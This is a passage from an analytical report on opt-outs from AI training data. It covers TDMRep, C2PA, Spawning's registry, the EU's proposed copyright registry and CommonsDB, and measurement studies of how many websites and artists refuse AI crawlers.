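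A registry would be a third route, one the attachment draft doesn't cover. It could still use the vocabulary, because Keller and Thomson allow other formats to adopt the categories. An operator could store `train-ai=n` beside a fingerprint and leave the meaning of "training" to the IETF, but would have to work out everything else.

### Statements attached to a page or file

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is older and ties in with the EU's rule on text and data mining. French publishers developed it through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), though it isn't an official W3C standard. Publishers can put it in a server header, in a page's code, in a file called tdmrep.json or in a document's metadata. The core of it is one line:

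```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

The value 1 reserves the right to mine the content and 0 does not. An optional second line, `tdm-policy`, points to terms, which may require payment. Hutiri and colleagues therefore describe the protocol as allowing nuanced rules, while Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, calls it binary and blanket. The flag is binary, and all the nuance is in the policy file. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, an article on a technology-industry advocacy site, argues that crawlers can't turn such policies into instructions at web scale. If that is correct, developers would read the flag and ignore the terms, and a publisher willing to allow mining for a fee would be recorded as refusing it.

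The article also argues that TDMRep's location-based controls add nothing to robots.txt. That seems too strong for the period before the shared training signal, when a publisher using robots.txt could only block named crawlers or all crawlers, including those of search engines. The TDMRep flag lets a publisher object to mining by anyone without blocking crawlers.

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, puts the statement inside the file. It defines signed records of a file's origin and edits, and a record can include an "assertion" that the file isn't available for training. The assertion could stay with the harbour picture on the forum, where the photographer doesn't control robots.txt. In their 2025 draft, Illyes and Thomson expected embedded preferences to be effective because they keep the metadata with the content.

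In practice, the record and the file often get separated. The Disruptive Competition Project observes that web platforms routinely strip metadata when they compress files, which is what happened to the last copy of the harbour picture. Even where the record survives, the signature identifies a signer, perhaps only a camera or an editing program, and doesn't establish that the signer owns the copyright. And if the photographer later changes their mind or sells the rights, old copies will still carry the original statement.

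Few people seem to use either method. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026) puts reported use of TDMRep at under 3% and reports fewer than 50 images signed with C2PA training assertions, but doesn't explain how the figures were obtained. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 companies, including almost all the global technology firms, some of which would have to build support for whatever signals regulators choose. Actual use of TDMRep may be well below 3%. Xue's *A Further Look Into the Prevalence of Various ML Opt–Out Protocols* (2024) checked 9.2 million records for Common Crawl and found that only 263, or about 0.003%, had a tdmrep.json file, although use has probably grown since. Low uptake is weak evidence that people don't want to opt out this way, because there is little reason to add a signal before developers promise to read it.

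### Spawning's Do Not Train registry

Spawning, a start-up co-founded by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, built the best-known registry for images. In 2022 it launched Have I Been Trained, a website for searching LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image links and captions. Stability AI drew training data from LAION-5B for its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Artists who found their pictures could add them to Spawning's Do Not Train registry, and site owners could register a whole domain.

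LAION-5B contains links to images, not the images themselves, so the entries were also location-based. The search tool partly made up for this, because the photographer could find the forum copy of the harbour picture by its appearance and register that address as well. But the photographer had to do the matching that software does in a content-based registry, each copy needed its own entry, and the search could only find copies in the dataset. Bitkom likewise complains that opting out single images depends on manual searches of limited collections or on browser extensions.

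Stability AI promised in December 2022 to leave registered images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. By March 2023, Spawning had counted 80 million opted-out works, equivalent to about 1.4% of the links in LAION-5B, while BigCode had heard from 44 programmers. The comparison favors Spawning because it counts works for one and people for the other, and a single domain entry can cover many pictures. Still, it shows how quickly location-based entries can add up when owners of large sites take part.

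Spawning also offered ai.txt, a file in which site owners declare what kinds of media developers may use for training. Developers were to read it when they downloaded the media, which for a dataset of links can be years after a crawler collected them, so that a change of mind could still count. Bitkom considers it a duplicate of robots.txt with vaguer terms, and doesn't address this difference in timing. (The name has since become ambiguous. Hutiri and colleagues discuss an unrelated ai.txt from 2025, and a 2026 draft submitted to the IETF, *AI.TXT*, proposes yet another.)

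In January 2026 Bitkom said its members had experience with both tools, but it reported outages and called the registry a single point of failure. It added that looking up items one by one is too slow for web-wide collection, and that Spawning has no robust check of ownership, so anyone could register a stranger's pictures. The ownership objection is serious, but the speed objection depends on how the operator shares the list. At 100 bytes per address, 80 million entries come to 8 gigabytes. A developer could download the whole list and compare it with its own links offline, so an outage at the registry would only delay the next update.

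### When two statements conflict

There are so many ways to state a preference that the same file can easily carry two different ones. Disruptive Competition Project gives the example of a site that sets `tdm-reservation: 1` while its robots.txt allows OpenAI's crawler. The owner may want to refuse everyone except OpenAI, may be happy for OpenAI to visit the site but not to mine it, or may have forgotten about one of the two files.

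Keller and Thomson propose a rule for cases where nothing else settles the preference. A use is refused if any statement refuses it, allowed if at least one statement allows it and none refuses it, and otherwise the preference is unknown. A contract that permits the use would normally override this rule. One participant asked on the group's mailing list, in *Priority conflict between HTTP Header and Robots.txt in draft-ietf-aipref-attach*, what should happen when a file's header contradicts robots.txt. Under Keller and Thomson's rule, a refusal in either place would take precedence.

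When one line contains the same label twice, only the last value counts, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` allows training. If the same two preferences arrive in separate statements, however, the result is a refusal. Developers can also only combine the statements they know how to read. In the example above, a developer whose software ignores TDMRep would see permission to crawl and no conflict.

Letting refusals override permissions protects people who object but disadvantages those who want their work used. If the forum's operator refuses training, the photographer can't override that refusal for the forum's copy by allowing training elsewhere, and would need a separate agreement. In a registry, the rule would also make false entries more harmful, because a stranger's refusal would override the real owner's permission. Keller and Thomson caution that a preference in robots.txt implies only that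 it came from the server, and that developers shouldn't assume anything about who expressed it.

The rule also applies to each file separately. Suppose the photographer's site refuses training and the forum allows it. The two copies have different addresses, and once the forum has stripped the metadata, nothing connects them, so neither copy has conflicting signals. A developer that obeyed every signal it found would leave out the photographer's copy and train on the forum's.

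## Taking in requests, checking ownership and running the registry

When someone asks a registry to list the harbour picture, the operator needs to know who is asking and whether that person is entitled to refuse. Identity is easier to establish because other institutions already record it in passports, company registers and login systems. Keller and Posth (2026) point out in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* that European copyright arises automatically, and that no public record shows which works it protects, who owns them or on what terms. The photographer therefore owned the picture as soon as they took it, without having to tell anyone.

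Publishers, libraries and rights organisations keep their own databases. The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers EU trademarks, mapped them in a study published in May 2026. The study found that information on works and their owners is spread across many disconnected databases, according to IP Helpdesk's *New EUIPO Study Paves the Way for Easier Access to Copyright Information* (2026). An operator can look up a song by a well-known band, but the harbour picture is probably in none of these databases.

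### What each check can establish

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control of an account | The requester can log in | Whether the account holder owns what is posted there |
| Control of a domain | The requester can change the site's settings | Who owns each item on the site |
| A rights organisation's database | The organisation lists this person as the work's owner | Recent sales, errors, and everyone who isn't a member |
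| A signed credential | A particular person or body made the claim, and nobody has altered it | Whether the claim is true |

BigCode used the account check. A domain check is similar. The operator sends the requester a random code, the requester publishes it in the domain's settings, and the operator looks for it there. Software can do this in seconds. Both checks suit location-based entries because whoever runs a site can already refuse crawlers through robots.txt, so a registry entry for the same site gives them no new power.

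A content-based entry also covers copies of a work on other sites. If the sailing forum's operator could register the harbour picture's fingerprint after proving control of the forum, the refusal would also apply to the copy on the photographer's own site. The operator of a content-based registry therefore needs some evidence about the work as well as the requester.

Rights organisations have the best evidence of this kind. A collecting society, which licenses works for its members and distributes the fees, has paid people for particular works and has usually heard from anyone who thought they should have been paid instead. But its agreement with a member may cover only certain uses, such as broadcasting, so it must also check that it can refuse AI training on the member's behalf. Many people who write or take photographs don't belong to a society.

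With a signed credential, a trusted body checks who someone is and issues them a digital certificate. The holder then signs each claim with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. As with C2PA, the signature doesn't prove ownership, but it makes the claimant easier to hold responsible. EBSI's *Open Rights Data Exchange*, a project description from the European blockchain programme, also describes using credentials to record how a work's owners split its royalties. That would be useful for songs with several owners, provided they all agree on the split.

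A registry might eventually help to create the missing ownership records. *Copyright Data AI Licensing*, a paper hosted by the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, proposes using opt-outs to gather ownership data and pooling it in a central European repository, which could make licensing easier. But if the registry accepts claims without checking them, people may trust those claims more because they are in an official database.

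### Contributors, publishers and people in the text

Under BigCode's rule, the decision in the NixOS case belonged to the project's administrators, who may own very little of the code. Contributors to an open-source project generally keep the copyright in what they write unless they have signed it over, so the contributor who objected may well have held rights in some of the files.

A registry could try to accept requests to remove one person's contributions. Git, which tracks changes in these projects, records an author for every change. But programmers type in the name and email address themselves, and other people later rewrite their lines. Deleting what remains of one person's work might leave a file that no longer runs, which would make it worse training data.

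If any contributor could withdraw a whole project, one person could overrule thousands. It seems better to let only administrators withdraw a whole repository, and to let other contributors withdraw files they wrote almost entirely themselves. BigCode's founders had hoped to offer something like this. It still wouldn't help a programmer whose work consists of small fixes in hundreds of files, and it is hard to think of a workable rule that would.

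When an author has sold a work, who can reserve the right to mine it depends on a contract that the registry's operator hasn't seen. Suppose a journalist sold an essay to a magazine in 2015. If the contract transferred the whole copyright, only the magazine can reserve that right. The journalist can reserve it if the magazine bought only the right to print the essay first. Many contracts from that time don't mention AI training, so the journalist and the magazine might both tick a box marked "I own the rights" in good faith.

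A better form would ask how the requester got the rights, which uses they cover and when they expire. Wolters Kluwer explains that industry identifiers remain authoritative for identifying works in the Commission study's design. But an ISBN only identifies the edition of a book, and doesn't show whether the author or the publisher may refuse training.

A registry of copyright reservations can't help people who are described in someone else's text. Suppose a newspaper profiles the nurse from the hospital portrait. The nurse owns no part of the article, so they have no copyright to reserve. They may have a data protection objection, but a passport proves only their name. If five nurses share that name, the operator also needs to know where this one works, and ends up collecting more information about a person who wanted companies to hold less. Accepting the objection also affects the journalist,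 who may want the article in the corpus. Removing the nurse's name might satisfy both of them, but a registry can't record that request if its entries can only allow or refuse a whole file.

### False claims

A stranger might register the harbour picture by mistake, out of spite, or in the hope that a developer will pay for permission. Spawning checks neither ownership nor identity, as Bitkom complains. An identity check would deter some of these people, but not a company that believes it bought the picture.

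Fingerprints make some false claims easier to notice. If the photographer has already registered the image, the registry can alert them when someone else registers one with a similar fingerprint. But if the stranger registers first, the photographer gets no alert and the stranger has the earlier date, so operators should not treat the date of registration as evidence of ownership. The photographer could instead offer the camera's original file or other pictures from the same afternoon, which a stranger who copied the image from a forum is unlikely to have.

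Registries of permissions can also expose false refusals. If someone registers a scan of a seventeenth-century painting as their own work, and a museum has already declared the painting free to use, an operator can compare the two lists and query the claim before developers see it. This only works for material that institutions have already declared, so it wouldn't help with the harbour picture, which isn't in a museum.

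### The Commission's feasibility study

The European Commission's study of an EU-wide registry goes into most detail on how an operator might take in requests at scale. The contract's estimated value was €300,000, according to the tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (European Commission, 2025). In April 2025 the Commission awarded it to the consulting firm Capgemini España and Visionary Analytics, a firm in Vilnius. The Commission asked them to consider a central or federated registry of works rather than websites. In a federated registry, separate organisations keep their own records, but developers can search them together.

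*AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes a study based on desk research, interviews, a survey and a workshop. The researchers found that existing opt-out methods are fragmented and often ineffective, and noted that developers' automated systems encounter contradictory signals. They concluded that a registry using content fingerprints could be useful, particularly where metadata is missing or unreliable. They chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard for recognising similar files, as the fingerprint.

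They recommended combining the two designs. *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* (McCarthy, 2026) reports a Commission official's account of the combined design, in which the EUIPO runs a central layer that answers queries, while collecting societies or national bodies take in the registrations. The photographer would deal with one of those bodies, and a developer in another country could find the entry without knowing which body had accepted it.

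According to Wolters Kluwer, any rightsholder should be able to register. A publisher with a large catalogue could send its records in bulk through a software interface, while an individual could fill in a form. ISCC software can run inside a web browser, so the photographer could compute the harbour picture's code and submit it without uploading the picture. That protects unpublished work, but the operator would have only the code and would need to ask for the picture if someone disputed the entry.

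The study also describes entries for whole websites. Developers would check these entries before crawling and skip the listed sites, without needing fingerprints. A domain check would be enough to verify the entries, so an operator could accept them with little effort from the first day and keep its more demanding checks for individual works.

Pinsent Masons reports that the registry would not store works, run a licensing marketplace or decide who owns a work. It also would not replace the identifiers and opt-out methods that industries already use. The original tender had mentioned licensing "when relevant". Wolters Kluwer suggests that detailed records could support a marketplace later, and notes that rightsholders could keep using other methods in the meantime.

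The registry sensibly does not adjudicate ownership. The operator would otherwise have to interpret contracts written under the laws of 27 countries, which courts already do. But the study also covers redress and dispute resolution, and an operator that cannot decide who owns a work can only ask both sides for evidence, mark the entry as contested, correct mistakes that one side admits, and carry out a court's judgment.

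It is difficult to decide how developers should treat an entry while it is being contested. If it still counts as a refusal, a false claimant can block training on a work for as long as a lawsuit takes. If the operator suspends it, anyone who wants to train on the work can lift a genuine refusal by disputing it. Keeping the refusal in force seems less harmful, because a developer can train on the work later but can't easily remove it from a trained model. The operator could then set a short deadline for the claimant to produce evidence, and delete the entry if none arrives.

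### What CommonsDB tested

*CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CommonsDB as a Commission-funded project to test a prototype registry of public domain and openly licensed works. It passed its target of five million works within 18 months, according to Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*. By October 2026, Keller and Posth counted over 6.6 million declarations, and they consider CommonsDB the largest known public registry built on the ISCC.

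To make a declaration, a museum computes the ISCC of an image and attaches a link to a standard statement, such as a Creative Commons licence or the mark for public domain works. It then signs the declaration with a key tied to its web domain and adds a timestamp. The project also used certificates that meet the EU's standards for electronic identification, so a developer can trace a declaration to a verified organisation.

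Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, quotes the project's strategy paper as concluding that "Identity is the hard part". Few of the institutions that hold relevant collections have certificates that can prove their identity. Ownership is still harder to prove, because an institution without a certificate can apply for one, but no office could certify that the photographer owns the harbour picture when no office knows who took it.

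CommonsDB largely avoided the ownership problem through its choice of participants. All the declarations McCarthy counted came from five suppliers: the Europeana Foundation (which runs a portal to European cultural collections), Wikimedia Sverige, the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, the National Gallery of Denmark and the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. They averaged about 1.3 million declarations each. If individual creators had registered the same number of works, with 100 each, the project would have had to check about 65,000 people.

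Public domain works are also simpler to check. In the EU, copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so for an old painting a curator needs the painter's date of death, which is probably already in the catalogue. Since the 2019 copyright directive, a faithful photograph of such a painting gets no new copyright. To check the harbour picture, an operator would need to know about any sale, agency contract or employer. Institutions also have little to gain from a false declaration, and making one could damage their reputations.

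The project is therefore good evidence that an operator can collect, sign and share millions of records. It provides much less evidence about handling anonymous applicants, rival claims or refusals, because its suppliers were all declaring that others could use the works. Keller and Posth conclude that registries should be close to the organisations that know the works and can correct errors. That is persuasive for museums and collecting societies, but a blogger has no such organisation. Somebody would have to run a registry for people without one, and it would probably receive the weakest evidence of ownership and the most disputes.

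### Cost, outages and who is in charge

The publishers' association STM objects that the Commission's registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies obey it (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*). The Commission's feasibility study gives indicative cost scenarios, but the cost will depend heavily on how carefully the operator checks claims. Storage and searching are cheap. At the CommonsDB conference, Sebastian Posth of the software company Liccium demonstrated that a copy of the whole registry, with 6.5 million records, could run on something like a Mac mini.

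If an employee spent five minutes checking each of 6.5 million claims, the work would take about 540,000 hours, or more than 300 people working for a year. An EU registry of works could easily be many times larger. Realistically, an operator can use software to check identity and rely on organisations that already have the records to check ownership, with staff reviewing only disputes and a sample of the other claims. That makes the registry affordable, but it lets in some false claims that nobody notices.

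Bitkom's complaint about Spawning's outages also applies to the central layer of the EU design, unless developers can keep their own copy of the list. CommonsDB lets heavy users synchronise its records to their own machines, but Wolters Kluwer describes the Commission's version as working mainly through online queries.

The burden on creators has already helped to stop a similar plan in Britain. In December 2024 the government favoured letting developers train on works unless the owners opted out, and considered a "do not train" registry as one way to do so. Respondents to its consultation objected that individuals and small businesses could not opt out across every platform and copy, and Pinsent Masons reports that the government has shelved the proposal. A fingerprint registry meets part of the objection, since one entry could cover many copies, but a photographer with 40,000 pictures still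 has to register them. Downes says that registering an open work has to be cheap or nearly free. Registering a refusal surely has to be as well, because people won't pay much to prevent a use they never asked for.

The idea of a registry also has supporters. *Key Issues* (2026), submitted to the Commission in October by Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, proposes both an opt-out standard and an EU registry. Like STM, Creative Commons worries that developers don't respect existing tools such as robots.txt, but unlike STM it thinks a registry is worth having.

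Nobody has settled who would run the system. *CommonsDB Final Conference* (2026), by Open Future, the think tank that led the project, calls building the registry "the easier part" and ends on the question of who should operate one. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission's study discusses governance options, but in Keller and Posth's view it left the main question open. They want the EUIPO to set standards, certify independent registries and combine their records into one authoritative view. Certification would let the EUIPO exclude from the combined results any registry that accepts too many false claims.

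The EUIPO has relevant experience from running TMView, which searches more than 140 million trademarks from many offices. But trademark offices examine applications and decide who owns each mark, so TMView returns records that have been checked. A similar service for copyright would often have to rely on unverified ownership claims.

At the September 2026 conference, the Commission's representative announced plans for a pilot with the EUIPO. *European Commission*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office, says only that the Commission will consider its next steps in light of the study and the EUIPO's work. A pilot would be more informative if it recruited a few thousand freelance photographers and writers rather than more museums, which would mostly repeat CommonsDB. It would also help to include works with known rival owners and to submit some false claims on purpose to see how many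 get through.

### Objections about personal data

AI companies mostly collect objections to the use of personal data through their own forms. An objection is easy to check when the person has an account. Meta can tell which user has objected and leave out that user's posts, much as GitHub does with its Copilot setting. But Meta has warned European users that it may still process information about them that appears in other people's posts and pictures, so a user's objection may not cover a photo of them that a colleague posts.

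People without an account have to show that the company holds something about them. When OpenAI introduced a removal form in 2023, it asked for the prompts that had led ChatGPT to mention the person, along with evidence of the answers. This gives the company something specific to look for, but people must question a chatbot about themselves before they can object, and they may miss information that a different prompt would have revealed. They also have to repeat the process for each company.

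California has built a central registry for deletion requests, although it covers data brokers rather than AI developers. The state's Delete Act of 2023 defines these as companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) to ask every registered broker at once to delete their data. Brokers had to start collecting the requests on 1 August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. They face fines of $200 a day for each request they fail to carry out.

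A resident proves that they live in California and then enters details such as their name, date of birth, postcode, email addresses and phone numbers. DROP converts these into hashes, codes that are always the same for the same input but are hard to turn back into the original. The broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches, so it can find the person without receiving a readable list of everyone who objected. If an email address matches several people in the broker's records, perhaps because a family shares it, the broker must stop selling the data of all of them instead of deleting it.

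DROP's operator never has to check ownership, because the right to object to the sale of personal data belongs to the person the data is about. This avoids the hardest part of running a copyright registry. False requests also do less harm, since impersonating someone mostly just reduces the advertising they receive.

However, the method would work poorly on a training corpus. A broker's file has a column for email addresses, but the newspaper's profile may identify the nurse only by a first name, a ward and a town, none of which produces a useful hash. California law also exempts much lawfully public information, and a developer that scrapes the web for its own models without selling the data isn't a broker. Extending DROP to AI training would therefore require a change in the law and a better way to find people in ordinary prose.

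## Getting people covered: who registers and what defaults do

A registry will protect almost nobody if few people make claims, even if its operator checks every claim perfectly. Nobody knows what share of the people entitled to object to AI training have done so, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers have instead counted the websites that publish a refusal, and most of the counts are low. The same studies give good reasons to doubt that the owners of the other sites accept AI training on their content.

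### Opt-outs on 3.4 million websites

In *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Lawenda crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl's archives, and 3,445,751 sites responded. A site counted as opting out if it blocked a known AI crawler by name from the whole site, carried a signal such as `ai-train=no`, used TDMRep, or had a plain-language note against training in one of a few standard files. Only 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Including sites that block all crawlers without mentioning AI would raise the range only to 1.19–4.03%.

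The count leaves out sites that block AI crawlers at the network level, because such blocks don't appear in the files Lawenda collected. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites refused to serve pages to two of Anthropic's crawler names in October 2024. Only 35 of those sites also had a robots.txt rule against those crawlers. A registry that copied its entries from robots.txt would therefore miss nearly all of these sites, though some operators may have wanted to save bandwidth and had no view about training.

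### Telling a platform's setting from an owner's choice

Many site owners have never seen their robots.txt file, because the company that hosts their shop or blog writes it for them. Lawenda therefore compared each file with the templates that vendors use, and worked out from help pages and archived copies what each template does by default. Files that matched no template but were identical on two or more opted-out sites probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classed the rest as individual files.

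Most shops on Shoptet, for example, an e-commerce platform with many Czech and Slovak shops, had the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. Archived copies of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that a single software release added it. Shoptet's help pages list these exact values as the default, and they were already selected in a trial shop opened in November.

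| Vendor | If the owner does nothing | Share of its sites that opt out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IdoSell (Polish shops) | AI crawlers are blocked | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops) | Search is allowed, training refused | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | No refusal | 0.19% |

Vendor defaults account for 78% of all opt-outs on the Czech list and 71% on the Slovak one, against 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Without Shoptet's line, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. The Czech rate is five times the German one mainly because different companies run the two countries' shops, so the national totals are a poor measure of how hostile site owners are to AI training. If the release did reach Shoptet's shops within those few weeks, the Czech rate more than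 quadrupled without any owner having to change their mind.

Lawenda calls this delegated consent, a preference that a platform or host sets on behalf of its users. Counting the individual files also overstates how many owners acted for themselves, since a check suggested that software had generated 43% of them. After ignoring trivial differences between files, Lawenda found individual refusals on only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites.

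### The refusals that Common Crawl can't list

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler, CCBot, rarely gets into the archive or onto any list made from it. A researcher who uses such a list to count refusals will miss many of the sites that refused.

Lawenda could measure the gap in Slovakia, where the national registry publishes all 493,505 registered domains. In a random sample of 10,000, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. In the sample, 2.75% of sites off the list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of sites on it. Opt-outs that didn't name CCBot were about equally common in both groups, so the blocks on CCBot explain the difference.

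The random sample also makes owners look more active, because vendor defaults produced only 30% of its opt-outs, while individual files produced 47%. The other four registries don't publish their lists, so their true rates are probably higher than the counts, by an unknown amount. A registry operator who used Common Crawl to find sites to invite, or to estimate coverage, would overlook many of the owners who had already opted out.

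### "Consent in Crisis" and what came after

Two years earlier, refusals had seemed to be spreading fast. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 domains behind three open training corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) and used archived copies to trace the sites' rules back to 2016. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in these corpora came from sites that fully blocked at least one of the AI developers or web archives tracked in the study. By April 2024, the share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the sites that supplied the most text, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

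Researchers expected the rise in sites restricting AI crawlers to continue, but it slowed among popular sites. Liu and colleagues observed a surge after OpenAI announced its crawlers, then slow growth, and a slight fall among the very largest sites by late 2024. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their rules against OpenAI's GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence, so their earlier refusals may have been partly a way to get paid.

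The number of rules kept growing across the wider web. Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025) found GPTBot named in 4.5% of desktop sites' robots.txt files, up from 2.9% a year earlier, though some of those files name it to allow it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the million most visited sites in September 2025.

| Date | Sites | What the researchers counted | Share |
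| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | The 2,000 largest sources of text in each corpus (Longpre and colleagues) | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 26.5% |
| April 2024 | Random sample of sites in the corpora (Longpre and colleagues) | Restrictive robots.txt rules | 3.4% |
| September 2025 | Thousand most visited (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Block on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| September 2025 | Million most visited (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti) | Block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
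| October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five countries (Lawenda) | Any opt-out | 1.3% |

The shares mostly reflect that popular sites refuse far more often. They aren't evidence of a decline, because each row covers different sites. In the five countries Lawenda studied, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites. Big publishers have lawyers, engineers and text that developers will pay for. Since they also supply a lot of text, opt-outs cover a larger share of a corpus than of its sites, but this does little to help a blogger or a photographer.

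Many owners who opt out do so incompletely. When a site in the 2024 audit restricted some other organisation's crawler, it also restricted OpenAI's in 91.5% of cases but Meta's in only 52.2%. Longpre and colleagues think the likelier reason is that owners didn't know about the smaller crawlers or couldn't keep their lists up to date, though a few may have preferred Meta. In addition, 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic says are not its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

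The audit also found that about 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling. Lawenda estimated that at most 0.092% of sites in any of the five countries had an opt-out in their terms. Most of this difference is probably due to how they defined a restriction. Longpre and colleagues counted any ban on crawling, even a 2015 ban on "automated access" that was presumably not written with language models in mind, while Lawenda counted only refusals of text and data mining or AI training.

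### What people write on their pictures

People also object in ways that opt-out counts don't include. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for these objections in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links with captions that had over two million downloads by July 2025. In subsets with English captions, they searched the captions and any text inside the images for copyright notices, and checked each file's metadata for a copyright entry. They also labelled 955 random images by hand for watermarks, and read the terms of service and robots.txt files of the 50 domains that supplied the most images.

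In the larger subset, 1.22 million of 47.7 million images (2.55%) had a copyright notice or metadata entry, which would mean about 122 million in the whole dataset. Watermarks were more common, appearing on 106 of the 955 images (11%).

In the smaller subset, 108,951 images had a copyright entry in their metadata, 10,585 had a notice in the caption and 4,307 had one in the picture. Fewer than 750 had more than one of these, so a dataset builder who checked only captions would miss over 90% of the marked images. Watermarks are also hard to find automatically. The best of the four detectors that Lee and colleagues tried missed about 40% of them, and about half of its detections were false.

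Of the images from the top 50 domains, 60% came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping, but only 3.2% came from domains whose terms mention AI. Roughly a quarter were on sites that blocked GPTBot completely. That block has no effect here because CommonPool consists of links, and anyone who trains on it downloads the images with software that isn't identified as GPTBot. Many of the sites also now block CCBot, the crawler for Common Crawl, which supplied CommonPool's links. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added this rule after the crawl.

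Not all of this is evidence of objections to AI. A copyright notice is a claim of ownership and doesn't mention training, some cameras add one to every file once the owner has entered a name, and a watermark may be a stock agency's advertisement. The terms of service are even weaker evidence, because almost half of the images from the top domains were on content delivery networks or website hosts. You can't tell from Amazon's terms for its storage servers what a photographer with pictures there would want. CommonPool recorded the address of each image but not of the page where it appeared, so nobody can easily find the terms the photographer chose.

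One image in nine has a watermark, and the people who add watermarks probably want credit, payment or control. Most will not have heard of TDMRep. A registry could reach some of them by offering to register a picture when they add the watermark or fill in the copyright field.

### What artists know and can do

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share work online, about two-thirds of whom considered themselves professionals. Over 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it.

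Of 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had never used it there, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file. Five pointed out that they also posted on other platforms, where their own robots.txt had no effect.

The sample probably overstates how strongly artists in general feel. The researchers recruited through artists' social circles and professional networks, and 83% of respondents had already done something to protect themselves from AI. Most of that group used Glaze, a tool for disguising artwork from AI models that Shan, a co-author of the survey, helped create. But most of these worried artists hadn't heard of robots.txt, and less worried artists are unlikely to know more about it.

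The researchers also checked the websites of 1,182 artists in two American professional associations. Squarespace let artists refuse AI crawlers with a single button, but only 17% of the artists on Squarespace had switched it on. The paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt, but none had done so. Every artist's site on Carbonmade, a small portfolio host, disallowed AI crawlers because the company had written that rule into everyone's robots.txt.

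Lawenda's study also covers Squarespace, where only 0.19% of live sites used the setting. Professional artists in America used the same kind of setting about 90 times as often as general Squarespace customers in central Europe did two years later. People with more to lose evidently act more often. But even among the artists, only about one in six used a free one-click tool, and a registry that requires forms and proof of ownership should reach a smaller share.

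### Agreement, ignorance or a wish to be found

Silence usually can't mean agreement to training, because people are just as silent when the default is a refusal. If leaving the setting alone showed what owners wanted, support for training would be over 99% among Squarespace owners, whose default allows it, and about 5% among IdoSell owners, whose default refuses it. It is much more likely that most people in both groups have never looked at the setting. Some of those who stay silent surely do agree, since most of the programmers BigCode interviewed, for instance, were neutral or positive about training.

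Only about 1% of Shoptet's shops had a line permitting every use, which is the closest the data comes to expressed agreement. About another third had no line at all, and it isn't clear whether their owners had cleared the setting or never received it. Longpre and colleagues explicitly decline to infer consent from a missing rule, and Hutiri and colleagues describe the arrangement as "opt-in by default".

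There is better evidence for ignorance, at least among artists, if ignorance includes not knowing how to refuse. Not knowing how would also explain why owners who clearly want to refuse block crawlers that don't exist. Distrust also plays a part. 77% of the artists who were new to robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. Explaining a registry better wouldn't help these artists unless they could also see that developers obeyed it.

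The third possibility is that owners stay silent because they want AI search tools to find and recommend them. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 start-up companies in October 2026. GPTBot appeared by name in 98 files, but only 11 sites blocked it from any of the six pages they checked. At least 87 companies, or whoever wrote their templates, had therefore named GPTBot without blocking it from those pages. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed protocol for consent and payment, cites Cloudflare data in which GPTBot is both the AI crawler that sites most often refuse and the one they most often explicitly allow. Shops, which depend on being found, also rarely refuse when the choice is theirs. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4% of popular shopping sites blocked GPTBot, compared with over 14% of news and entertainment sites.

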